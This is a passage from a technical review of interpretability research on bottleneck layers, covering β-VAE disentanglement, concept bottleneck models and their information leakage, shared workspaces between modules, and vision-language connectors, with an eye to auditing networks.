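An autoencoder is trained without labels. Its encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a narrow layer, and its decoder learns to rebuild the input from that layer. Some researchers hoped this would make each unit in the narrow layer represent one factor, such as an object's size or position.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made the best-known attempt. They started from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, whose encoder gives each narrow-layer unit a mean and a spread instead of a single value. Training draws a random value for each unit from that range, and the decoder works from the values drawn. If x is the image and z the list of values, the β-VAE learns to maximise

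E\[log p(x|z)\] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws of z.

The second term is a charge for using the narrow layer. q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution in which every unit varies independently with mean 0 and spread 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the fixed one. For one unit with mean μ and spread σ it comes to

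D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit that ignores the image keeps a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and has no penalty. A unit with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82. The loss multiplies this penalty by β, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE. At β = 4 the penalty becomes about 3.3, so using the unit lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

This penalty limits the layer's capacity in a way that width alone doesn't. For instance, hiding several readings in the digits of one number would require a tiny spread, because a larger one would let the random draw scramble the later digits. The −ln σ² term heavily penalizes a tiny spread. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes β as restricting the "effective encoding capacity" of the bottleneck.

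Higgins and colleagues tested the method on 737,280 simple images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. The narrow layer had ten units. They scored the layer using pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. They averaged the differences between the two images' unit values over many pairs, then trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these averages. The classifier was 99.2% accurate with the β-VAE at β = 4, 61.6% with the ordinary VAE, and 84.9% with principal component analysis, a much simpler method of compressing data.

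The researchers also changed one unit of the trained β-VAE at a time and looked at what the decoder drew. One unit moved the shape horizontally, another moved it vertically, a third changed its size, and two more rotated it. This directly shows that the decoder used these units to set the shape's position, size and rotation.

The decoder reconstructs the image from the narrow layer alone, but that layer doesn't retain everything in the image. A higher β often made the reconstructions blurrier and lost factors that affect only a few pixels, so a small detail that matters to an auditor may never reach the narrow layer. The units separated the factors best at intermediate values of β, because the network has to mix the factors together again if the capacity falls below what they need.

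Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether results like this are reliable, and began with a proof that no method can guarantee them. Suppose the images show a dot whose horizontal position a and vertical position b vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2  and  v = (a − b)/√2

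The values u and v are the dot's positions along the two diagonals. Like a and b, they vary independently and follow the same bell curve. An autoencoder whose units hold u and v can rebuild the images just as well as one whose units hold a and b, but moving the dot to the right changes both u and v. The images don't show which description is intended.

Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixings exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not the factors follow bell curves. In the weather network, a mixing of the two units in B left every forecast unchanged. Their result is stronger because the mixed units are also statistically independent, so a training objective that requires independence can't rule out these mixings.

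Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether real data and real networks might still favour the intended factors. They used six methods, including β-VAE, on seven sets of images. Each method had six settings for how strongly it encouraged separation, and each setting had 50 runs that differed only in their random starting point. Every model had ten units in its narrow layer.

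On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the units separated the factors. The method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the remaining 41%. The starting point often mattered enough for a run with a bad setting to beat one with a good setting.

The good runs were also hard to recognise without labels, because the scores available, such as reconstruction error, were not a useful guide. Settings that worked well on one set of images beat or matched a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same images and the same measure of separation. The figure fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the measure was different too. Higgins and colleagues had suggested choosing β with the help of some labels or by looking at what each unit does. Their 99% result shows that training can produce a well-separated layer,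 but someone without labels would still have to check each trained layer.

The images in these experiments were mostly simple, and Locatello and colleagues didn't test whether people found the better-separated models easier to interpret. The problem also affects single units more than whole layers, since a linear probe can undo the kind of mixing in the dot example. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures of separation don't always agree. Both versions recommend that researchers be explicit about any supervision they use, including indirect supervision.

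### The narrow layers of InceptionV1

Image classifiers often contain narrow layers that information can bypass. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, splits its computation into parallel branches. In some of these, a 1×1 convolution first combines the channels at each position into far fewer channels. A larger convolution, which also covers neighbouring positions, then has fewer channels to process and needs less computation. Anything the narrow layer discards can still reach later layers through another branch.

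In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) traced how one neuron's response depends on others. They found that the units in these narrow layers are "often polysemantic", meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. So they usually skipped the narrow layer and connected the neurons after it directly to the wider layer before it.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose the wide layer has a fur detector and a wheel detector, and the narrow layer has two units:

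p = fur + wheel

q = fur − wheel

Neither p nor q has a simple meaning, but if a later neuron adds them, the wheels cancel out and it gets 2 × fur. Voss and colleagues find connections like this by multiplying the weights into the narrow layer by the weights out of it. They call the results expanded weights. In the example, the expanded weight is 2 for fur and 0 for wheels.

The calculation ignores the nonlinear step between the layers, so it can give the wrong answer. If p and q pass through ReLU, an image with a wheel and no fur gives p = 1 and q = 0 instead of −1. The later neuron then responds to the wheel, although its expanded weight on the wheel is 0.

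Voss and colleagues report a real case of the same kind. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Neurons two layers back that respond to fine texture can excite or inhibit these boundary detectors, depending on how the textures are arranged. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the neurons seem unconnected. Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the connection separately for particular images to catch such cases.

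This is the most direct evidence here that a narrow layer can be harder to read than its neighbours, at least one unit at a time. But it is a remark from people with long experience of the network, who don't count the polysemantic units or compare their rate with the rate in wide layers. Superposition and the mixing of units are both plausible explanations.

### How much of its input a narrow layer preserves

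Whether people can name a layer's units is separate from how much information the layer retains. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a layer's input could be restored from its output in nine image classifiers, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

A convolutional layer computes the output at each position from a small patch of its input. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for that patch, and fitted a linear decoder to restore the patch. They then scored the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images:

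R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect restoration, and 0 means that the decoder did no better than always answering with the average patch.

A stronger decoder might restore more, so Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of layers with decoders that added a nonlinear network of increasing width. They set two criteria in advance. Going from the second-widest decoder to the widest should change the score by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, and a decoder fitted to shuffled patches, where there is nothing real to learn, should score below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases. The results met neither criterion, since the score changed by less than 0.01 in 63% of cases and the shuffled patches scored below 0.1 in 58%. All the failures on the first criterion came from layers that do compress their input. The scores for narrow layers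 are therefore lower bounds, and the researchers present them that way.

In ResNet-50, the first of the 1×1 layers that narrow each block scored 0.84, and the scores of these layers fell with depth. The 1×1 layers that widen each block back out scored close to 1.0 throughout the network. The loss in the narrowing layers is less serious than it looks, because ResNet-50's shortcuts bypass them.

Width was a poor guide to how much a layer loses. Four ResNet-50 layers each compress 1,152 numbers into 128, yet they scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The inputs to the layer that scored 0.85 were easier to compress, since about 450 directions captured 98% of the variance in its input patches, compared with about 870 to 970 for the other three. Across the networks, the number of directions needed divided by the number of output channels predicted the scores better than the ratio of the layers' sizes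 did.

Training didn't consistently help narrow layers preserve their input. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained layers with copies that had random weights. In SqueezeNet, a small classifier, the trained narrowing layers scored 0.167 higher on average than the random ones, but in DenseNet121 they scored 0.059 lower. Averaged over all layers, training lowered the score in 10 of the 13 models, four of which were versions trained on smaller images. This comparison is more trustworthy than the scores, because switching from the linear decoder to the widest one reversed its direction in only 2 of 20 cases.

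This seems to be partly because training affects the score in opposing ways. Giving random weights the directions that the trained weights respond to raised the score in 11 of the 13 models, but making the random units fire as rarely as the trained ones lowered it in all 13.

These scores have important limits for auditing a network. Each one compares a layer only with its own input, so a late layer can score highly even if earlier layers have already discarded most of the image. The score also gives more weight to whatever varies most. A layer could score 0.99 and still lose a rare feature that accounts for less than 1% of the variance, and an auditor might be looking for that feature. A linear decoder that restores 1,152 numbers also doesn't make any of them meaningful to a person or show that later layers use them.

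None of these studies trained the same network with and without a narrow layer and tested both versions with the same probes, so they can't show whether narrowness itself makes a network easier to read. They suggest that narrow layers often keep the structure their training rewards, such as the differences between phones or the position of a shape. The meaning of a single unit depends much more on the details of training, and in Locatello and colleagues' experiments it depended partly on chance.

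## Layers trained to hold named concepts

If chance partly determines what a narrow layer's units mean, one solution is to choose the meanings in advance and train the units to match. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older way to do this. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

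### How the model works

```
photograph x → concept predictor g → concepts ĉ = g(x) → label predictor f → species ŷ = f(ĉ)
```

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by taking an ordinary network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and adding a loss that penalizes the difference between each unit's value and its concept label. Every training example therefore needs concept labels c as well as the correct answer y.

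Let L_C be the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y), so f learns from the true concepts.
- Sequential: g trains in the same way and then stays fixed, while f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so f learns from the predicted concepts.
- Joint: f and g together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

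The constant λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes errors in predicting the concepts. Joint training produces an ordinary network when λ is near zero and approaches sequential training when λ is very large.

A person can correct the model while using it. Suppose the model predicts a black wing, but a birdwatcher can see that the wing is brown. She can set "black wing" to 0, and f computes a new answer without retraining. The correction also tests whether the concept's value causally affects the answer.

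### Birds and knees

The bird task used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, and gave every photograph of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most photographs of crows have the label "black wing", all of them get it. The knee task used 36,369 X-rays, which radiologists had graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis. Each X-ray had its own labels for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

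The knee figures below are root mean square errors, and the bird figures are error rates in percent. The standard network was not trained on concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
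| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

Concept training lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on birds but did not lower it on knees. The standard network also had a layer with one unit per concept, and removing that layer barely changed its errors (0.443 on knees and 17.3% on birds). The loss of accuracy on birds therefore came from the concept training, which also made the concepts easier to recover than they were from a layer of the same width trained without concept labels.

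Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true values from the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups. They call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike.

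Corrections helped independently trained models most, probably because f had learned from true concept values. But they didn't help the joint bird model, which had the best species accuracy of the three, and they slightly increased the error of a joint knee model with λ = 0.01. The makeshift way of entering corrections may have been part of the problem on birds. The joint bird model passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a score to stand for "yes". A version that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error rose to 22.4%.

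### How a "yes" can carry more than "yes"

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for "black wing" on the first and 0.8 on the second. Both values mean "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can learn to answer "first species" above 0.85 and "second species" below it, and always be right, even though the true concept is the same for both species.

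This is leakage, information that passes through a concept layer without belonging to the concepts it names. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts. Here the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer and the predicted value removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

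Joint training rewards this. A common concept loss for a true "yes" is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability, so the loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.223 at p = 0.8. Lowering the second species from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore adds about 0.06 to the average concept loss, but it can cut the average species loss from 0.69, the loss for a coin flip, to almost zero. This lowers the total loss at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.01 the added concept loss barely affects the total.

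Leakage can also make a true correction harmful. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a bird of the second species and confirms that its wing is black by setting the value to 1. This raises the value above 0.85, so the model predicts the first species.

The concept layer is still a cut, because f receives no other input. It is complete only for someone who reads the exact values, because reading them as "yes" or "no" leaves out information that f receives.

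### The experiments that established leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single unit was carrying information beyond its named concept. The independent and sequential models mostly stayed close to the error from the true concept, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

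But leakage can occur without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help distinguish odd from even. After training and freezing the concept predictor, they trained a label predictor on its two probabilities. The label predictor was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

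Their explanation is that a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. The probability therefore contains some information about how the digit looks, which in this data is related to whether it is even.

Mahinpei and colleagues then tried concepts with no meaning at all. They divided the space of images with random planes and trained a network to predict which side of each plane an image was on. They compared soft concepts, meaning the predicted values, with hard concepts, meaning a plain yes or no. These are the percentages of digits correctly classified as odd or even:

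| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. With enough units, a layer of arbitrary "concepts" let through most of the useful information about the image. Hard concepts let through less, but still a good deal. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts explain the answer.

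Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, and the model had units for only two of them. Knowing only those two facts allows at most 75% accuracy, since they settle the answer only when both are true or both are false. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time, and both of its units had picked up information about the missing fact.

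### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to round the values before f receives them. In the example of the two species, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the leakage but also leaves the model unable to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this pattern on artificial data with uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with soft (unrounded) concepts and fell to about 50%, as it should have, with hard (rounded) ones.

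Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared hard and soft models on more realistic tasks. On CUB, their soft joint model with λ = 0.01 identified 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right on only 0.1% of the photographs. The hard model identified 79.5% of the birds and got all the concepts right on 68.0% of the photographs. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", the hard model scored 46.6% and the soft joint model 48.0%.

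They attributed part of the loss to predicting each concept separately, which can produce impossible combinations such as fur and scales. Their improved version predicts the concepts one after another, using those already predicted. It identified 81.7% of the birds and got every concept right on 81.4% of photographs, and it scored 48.5% on the hospital task. It also improved with corrections, while the soft joint models got worse. Training was slower, with each pass through the hospital training set taking 173 seconds instead of 27.

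The bird comparison isn't quite like for like, because the hard models had a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones a linear one. A deeper problem, which Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, is that all photographs of a species share one set of concept labels, so a network can recognise the species first and fill in the concepts from that. Even hard concepts can then act as a code for the species. The near-equality of 81.7% and 81.4% is what we would expect if the network did this, but it doesn't prove that it does.

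### Side channels

A designer can add a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed units z that f takes as input along with the concepts. It carries information the concepts leave out, which then doesn't have to pass through the named units.

Imagine four equally common species, one for each combination of black or white wings and long or short tails. Identifying a species takes 2 bits. If "black wing" is the only named concept and nothing leaks, the model has 1 bit and is right half the time. If one unnamed unit learns to track the tail, the model is right every time. In general,

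I(y; c, z) = I(y; c) + I(y; z | c)

The first term is the information the named concepts provide about the answer. The second is the information the side channel adds beyond what the named concepts provide, so someone reading only the named concepts will miss the source of any accuracy it adds. The named units are no longer a cut, just as layer B stopped being one in the weather network when a skip connection went around it.

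Havasi and colleagues gave their bird model 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. When they trained it on only some of the concepts, the side channel made up the difference in accuracy between hard and soft models. Eight such units can distinguish 256 cases, so the channel had ample room for the species itself. To show how far a model needs one, they define a completeness score

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the share of the available information about the answer that the true concepts contain. It is ½ in the example of the four species, and 1 if the concepts contain everything relevant in the image. The model can also answer without the side channel, by averaging over the values that z usually takes given the concepts. Its accuracy then falls back to that of a model that never had one.

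Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting "black wing" would leave an uncorrected copy in z. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked, although less well on birds when the model had trained on only one or two groups of concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) proposed ways to reduce the leakage that unrestricted side channels introduce.

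An extra unit doesn't reliably learn the missing information either, which is a familiar problem with unsupervised bottleneck units. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to their model with two of the three facts, the unit didn't consistently learn the third and sometimes contained information about the other two.

### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the concepts themselves. Their model computes two vectors for each concept, ĉ⁺ for when it is present and ĉ⁻ for when it is absent, together with a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

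ĉ = p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻

A person who corrects "black wing" sets p to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the two vectors in the mixture. The researchers made such corrections at random during training so that the label predictor would learn to respond to them.

On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, the embedding model beat models with one number per concept by up to 45% in accuracy. On a set of celebrity faces, it was about 5% more accurate than a network with no concept training. It also responded well to corrections and tolerated a few mistaken ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the "incorrect" vectors still carry useful information about the answer, which would explain this tolerance. If so, the vector for "no black wing" holds more than the absence of a black wing.

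They argue that all information in their model flows through concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole vector. All the information does pass through the vectors, but it can bypass the probabilities, which are the part a person reads. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore suggests that embedding models may be less interpretable than the original concept bottleneck models.

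### Where the accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of the answer bypasses the readable concepts. They trained original and embedding models on CUB, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone. They did this with the shared species labels and again with the original labels for each photograph. The table gives percentages of birds correctly identified:

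| Model | Labels | Whole model | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Embedding | Species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Original | Photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Embedding | Photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

For the embedding model, the scores alone gave accuracy 7 points below the whole model's with species labels and 15 points below with photograph labels. A probe on the full vectors recovered nearly all of the difference, so the vectors held the information missing from the scores. The original model's smaller gaps could come simply from differences in how the probe and the model's own label predictor were trained. Rounding the scores barely reduced accuracy with species labels, which fits the idea that those concepts act as a code for the species.

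Saralajew and colleagues estimated how accurate a model could be if it used only the named attributes. They trained classifiers on each photograph's attribute labels, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. This isn't a strict upper limit, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and an image can show shades of difference that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, many models are about twice as accurate.

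Much of the rest seems to come from parts of the image unrelated to the concept. When each concept score could depend on the whole bird, a probe on the scores identified 72% of species. When each score depended on a patch 33 pixels wide, the probe identified 43%, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. Adding joint training to the patch model raised the probe's accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%. Changing the patch size required changing the image network, so other differences between the networks may have contributed.

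They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 for blurring a random patch, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The patch model's scores responded much more, but often to the wrong part. After training on species labels, its scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time, and its scores for bodies, wings and tails tended to depend on the head. Training on photograph labels raised the figure for the body to 46%. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen something similar in maps of which pixels influence a concept, where "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, though they cautioned that such maps may be unsuitable for these models.

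A unit can predict "curved beak" accurately, and the model can use that prediction, even when the unit's output depends little on the beak in the picture. Someone who corrects the unit after looking at the beak is then relying on the wrong kind of evidence. This failure is different from leakage into the label predictor.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more information about the answer a predicted concept carries than its true value does. The excess was 0.052 for an original concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.002 for a model called ECBM, in one training run each. ECBM scores lowest because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so training does little to push extra information into them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) avoids this problem by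 also counting information that bypasses the concepts as leakage.

Saralajew and colleagues want to keep some leakage because they accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete set of concepts may need it to be accurate. That seems reasonable for someone who wants a good bird classifier. But a layer that is only mostly explained by its named concepts is much less useful to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden reason for a decision.

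### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A layer of named concepts is harder to build for text than for bird classification because nobody has a list of concepts that covers everything a sentence might express. Early systems avoided the problem by only classifying texts. One of them, the Text Bottleneck Model, used GPT-4 to label each text with concepts and fitted a linear predictor to the labels. This took several queries per text, which limited its experiments to about 250 texts from each dataset.

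Sun and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) put the concept layer inside the language model. Their method needs no GPT-4 labels, handled classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts, and can also generate text. The researchers rate their own method's explanations as faithful. *Concept Layers* (2025), a rival proposal, objects that Sun and colleagues' method still relies on an outside language model to generate the concepts, that the concepts are specific to one task, and that the bottleneck sits at the last layer.

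The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes how the company derived more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens with them. A concept module between the transformer and the output then splits the model's final state into three parts:

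score of a token = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part learns from the annotator's labels. The unknown part consists of concepts the model forms without labels, and the residual carries what neither captures. The sum is exact, so one can calculate precisely how much each concept contributed to a token's score.

The contributions to a score can add up exactly while the named concepts account for only part of it. Suppose "doctor" scores 6.0, with 3.5 from named concepts, 2.0 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the residual, while "nurse" scores 5.8, with 4.0, 1.5 and 0.3. The model ranks "doctor" higher, but the named concepts alone would put "nurse" first. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is too strong because the unknown concepts and the residual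 also contribute. The unknown concepts may turn out to be interpretable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. But people had to work out what these meant after training, which named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

All the performance figures are Guide Labs' own. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't isolate how the concepts affect performance, since the models also differ in data and design. The company's experiments with smaller models are more informative, because they compare networks with and without the concept module at equal computing power. The module lowered performance slightly, and the gap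 didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately and sent less of their output through the residual. The unknown concepts could account for that decrease, so a smaller residual doesn't by itself show that the named concepts play a larger role.

In a forum thread about *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous commenter objected that training a model to look interpretable could produce concept labels with no causal effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this objection, because every concept's contribution changes the token's score. Leakage is still possible, because a unit labelled "medicine" could also carry information about something else, and the size of its contribution wouldn't reveal this.

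The module's position also limits what it can reveal. It comes after all the transformer's layers, so its concepts describe the final state, from which the model picks a token. They would not include a consideration that shaped an earlier step but left no separate trace in that state.

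## Channels between modules

Concept layers are meant to control what a layer holds. An auditor could instead leave each module unchanged and read only the messages between modules. The receiving module has to be able to use these messages, which rules out formats that work only for the sender. But the receiver is usually another network, and it may be able to use a format that people can't understand.

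### A workspace that modules share

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built networks whose modules communicate through a small shared memory, an arrangement they took from global workspace theory in cognitive science. A module can be a small network of its own or a single position in a transformer. Each module k has its own state hₖ, and the workspace M is a short list of vectors called slots. At every stage, the modules first compete to write to the slots:

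M ← softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q come from what the slots already hold, the keys K and values V come from the modules' states, and d is the length of a key. The better a module's key matches a slot's query, the more of that module's value goes into the slot. A gate then blends the result with the slot's old contents, so the workspace also serves as a memory. In the second step, the broadcast, every module reads from the slots:

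hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value from slot j and sₖⱼ is the weight that module k gives it.

Suppose a weather-forecasting network has modules for cloud, wind and pressure, which score 2, 1 and 0 for one slot. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so anyone who reads the slot finds a blend of three messages. Goyal and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which only the highest-scoring modules may write. If only one may write, the slot receives just the cloud module's message.

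The workspace usually had four or eight slots. In one task, a transformer had to decide whether three clusters of dots in a picture formed an equilateral triangle. It divided the picture into 256 patches, which could exchange information only through eight slots. It learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary transformer.

More slots were not always better. On videos of bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots and measured how well the network kept different balls apart (1 is perfect) and how far its predictions were off:

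| Workspace | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None, modules communicate in pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The paper presents the drop at ten slots as support for limiting the channel's capacity. The result is striking, but it comes from one kind of network on one task. On a harder video task, where the network had to track a hidden object, the best workspace version located the object 71.3% of the time and an ordinary transformer 70.8%. The workspace in that task had eight slots for only about ten positions, so it was hardly a bottleneck.

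Whether the workspace carries all the information used for the answer depends on where the answer is computed. In the triangle task, the network computes its answer from an extra position that starts with no information about the picture. That position receives information only through the slots, so the slots at all four layers together are a cut. They are not a cut if a module that contributes to the answer also receives the input directly.

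Goyal and colleagues argue that a shared channel, or workspace, forces the modules to adopt a common language. An auditor could then use one decoder for every module's messages. However, their experiments measure performance and how the modules divide the work, and the contents of the workspace's slots seem to be untested. The closest evidence is maps of which modules were active while a network drew rows of handwritten digits. Without a workspace, one module was active for every pixel, but when the network had a workspace, one module specialised in the digits and two others covered different parts of the background. The maps help explain the modules' roles but don't show what the modules communicated.

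### From pictures to words

A vision-language model joins two networks that usually trained separately:

```
picture → image encoder → connector → language model → caption
```

The encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. The connector maps these into the space of word embeddings, the language model's input vectors. The language model gets nothing else from the picture, so the connector's output is a cut for visual information.

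The size of this channel varies widely. The system in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) inserts two vectors per picture. BLIP-2's query module condenses each picture into a small, fixed number of vectors. Other connectors pass on one vector for every patch of the picture.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a connector that passes on every image patch. The image encoder was trained only on images, and the language model, GPT-J, only on text. A single linear layer between them was the only part trained on captioned images. It passed on 196 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 800,000 numbers in all.

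The researchers tried to read the channel by replacing each vector from 1,000 photographs with the five words whose embeddings were nearest. They used CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well words match a picture, to compare these words with the photographs. The words scored 19.17 on average, while words from randomly chosen vectors scored 19.22. The model's own captions scored 23.62, so the vectors contained enough information to describe the photographs, but the nearest words did not reveal it.

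Schwettmann and colleagues then looked for where the words appear. For each photograph, they estimated how much every neuron in GPT-J's MLP layers contributed to the first noun in the caption. They converted the output weights of the top neurons into words, much as the logit lens does with activations. For example, a neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures, and its weights decoded to words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

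About half of these neurons decoded mainly to recognisable English words. Their words scored 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers matched neurons with the wrong photographs. Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing the top 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from pictures to language happens inside the language model rather than at the connector.

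*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) found similar neurons in the language models of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP has a query module like BLIP-2's, so these neurons aren't limited to models with a linear connector.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, object to earlier researchers' practice of comparing image vectors with word embeddings. A word embedding represents a word before the language model has taken the rest of the sentence into account. In "building with many stories", the embedding of "stories" doesn't distinguish floors from tales, but the activation a few layers later can. *LatentLens* therefore compares image vectors with these later activations. Krojer and colleagues ran almost 3 million picture captions through each language model, stored activations from eight layers, and found the five activations most similar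 to each image vector.

GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the picture, and its verdicts agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 cases. With this method, 68% of the image vectors were interpretable, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested. The figure was 32% for comparison with word embeddings, the kind of test Schwettmann and colleagues used at the connector, and 24% for the logit lens.

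The image vectors were readable as soon as they entered the language model. But the most similar text activations tended to come from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. If GPT-J's image vectors also arrived in the format of its middle layers, a search among word embeddings would have missed their meaning.

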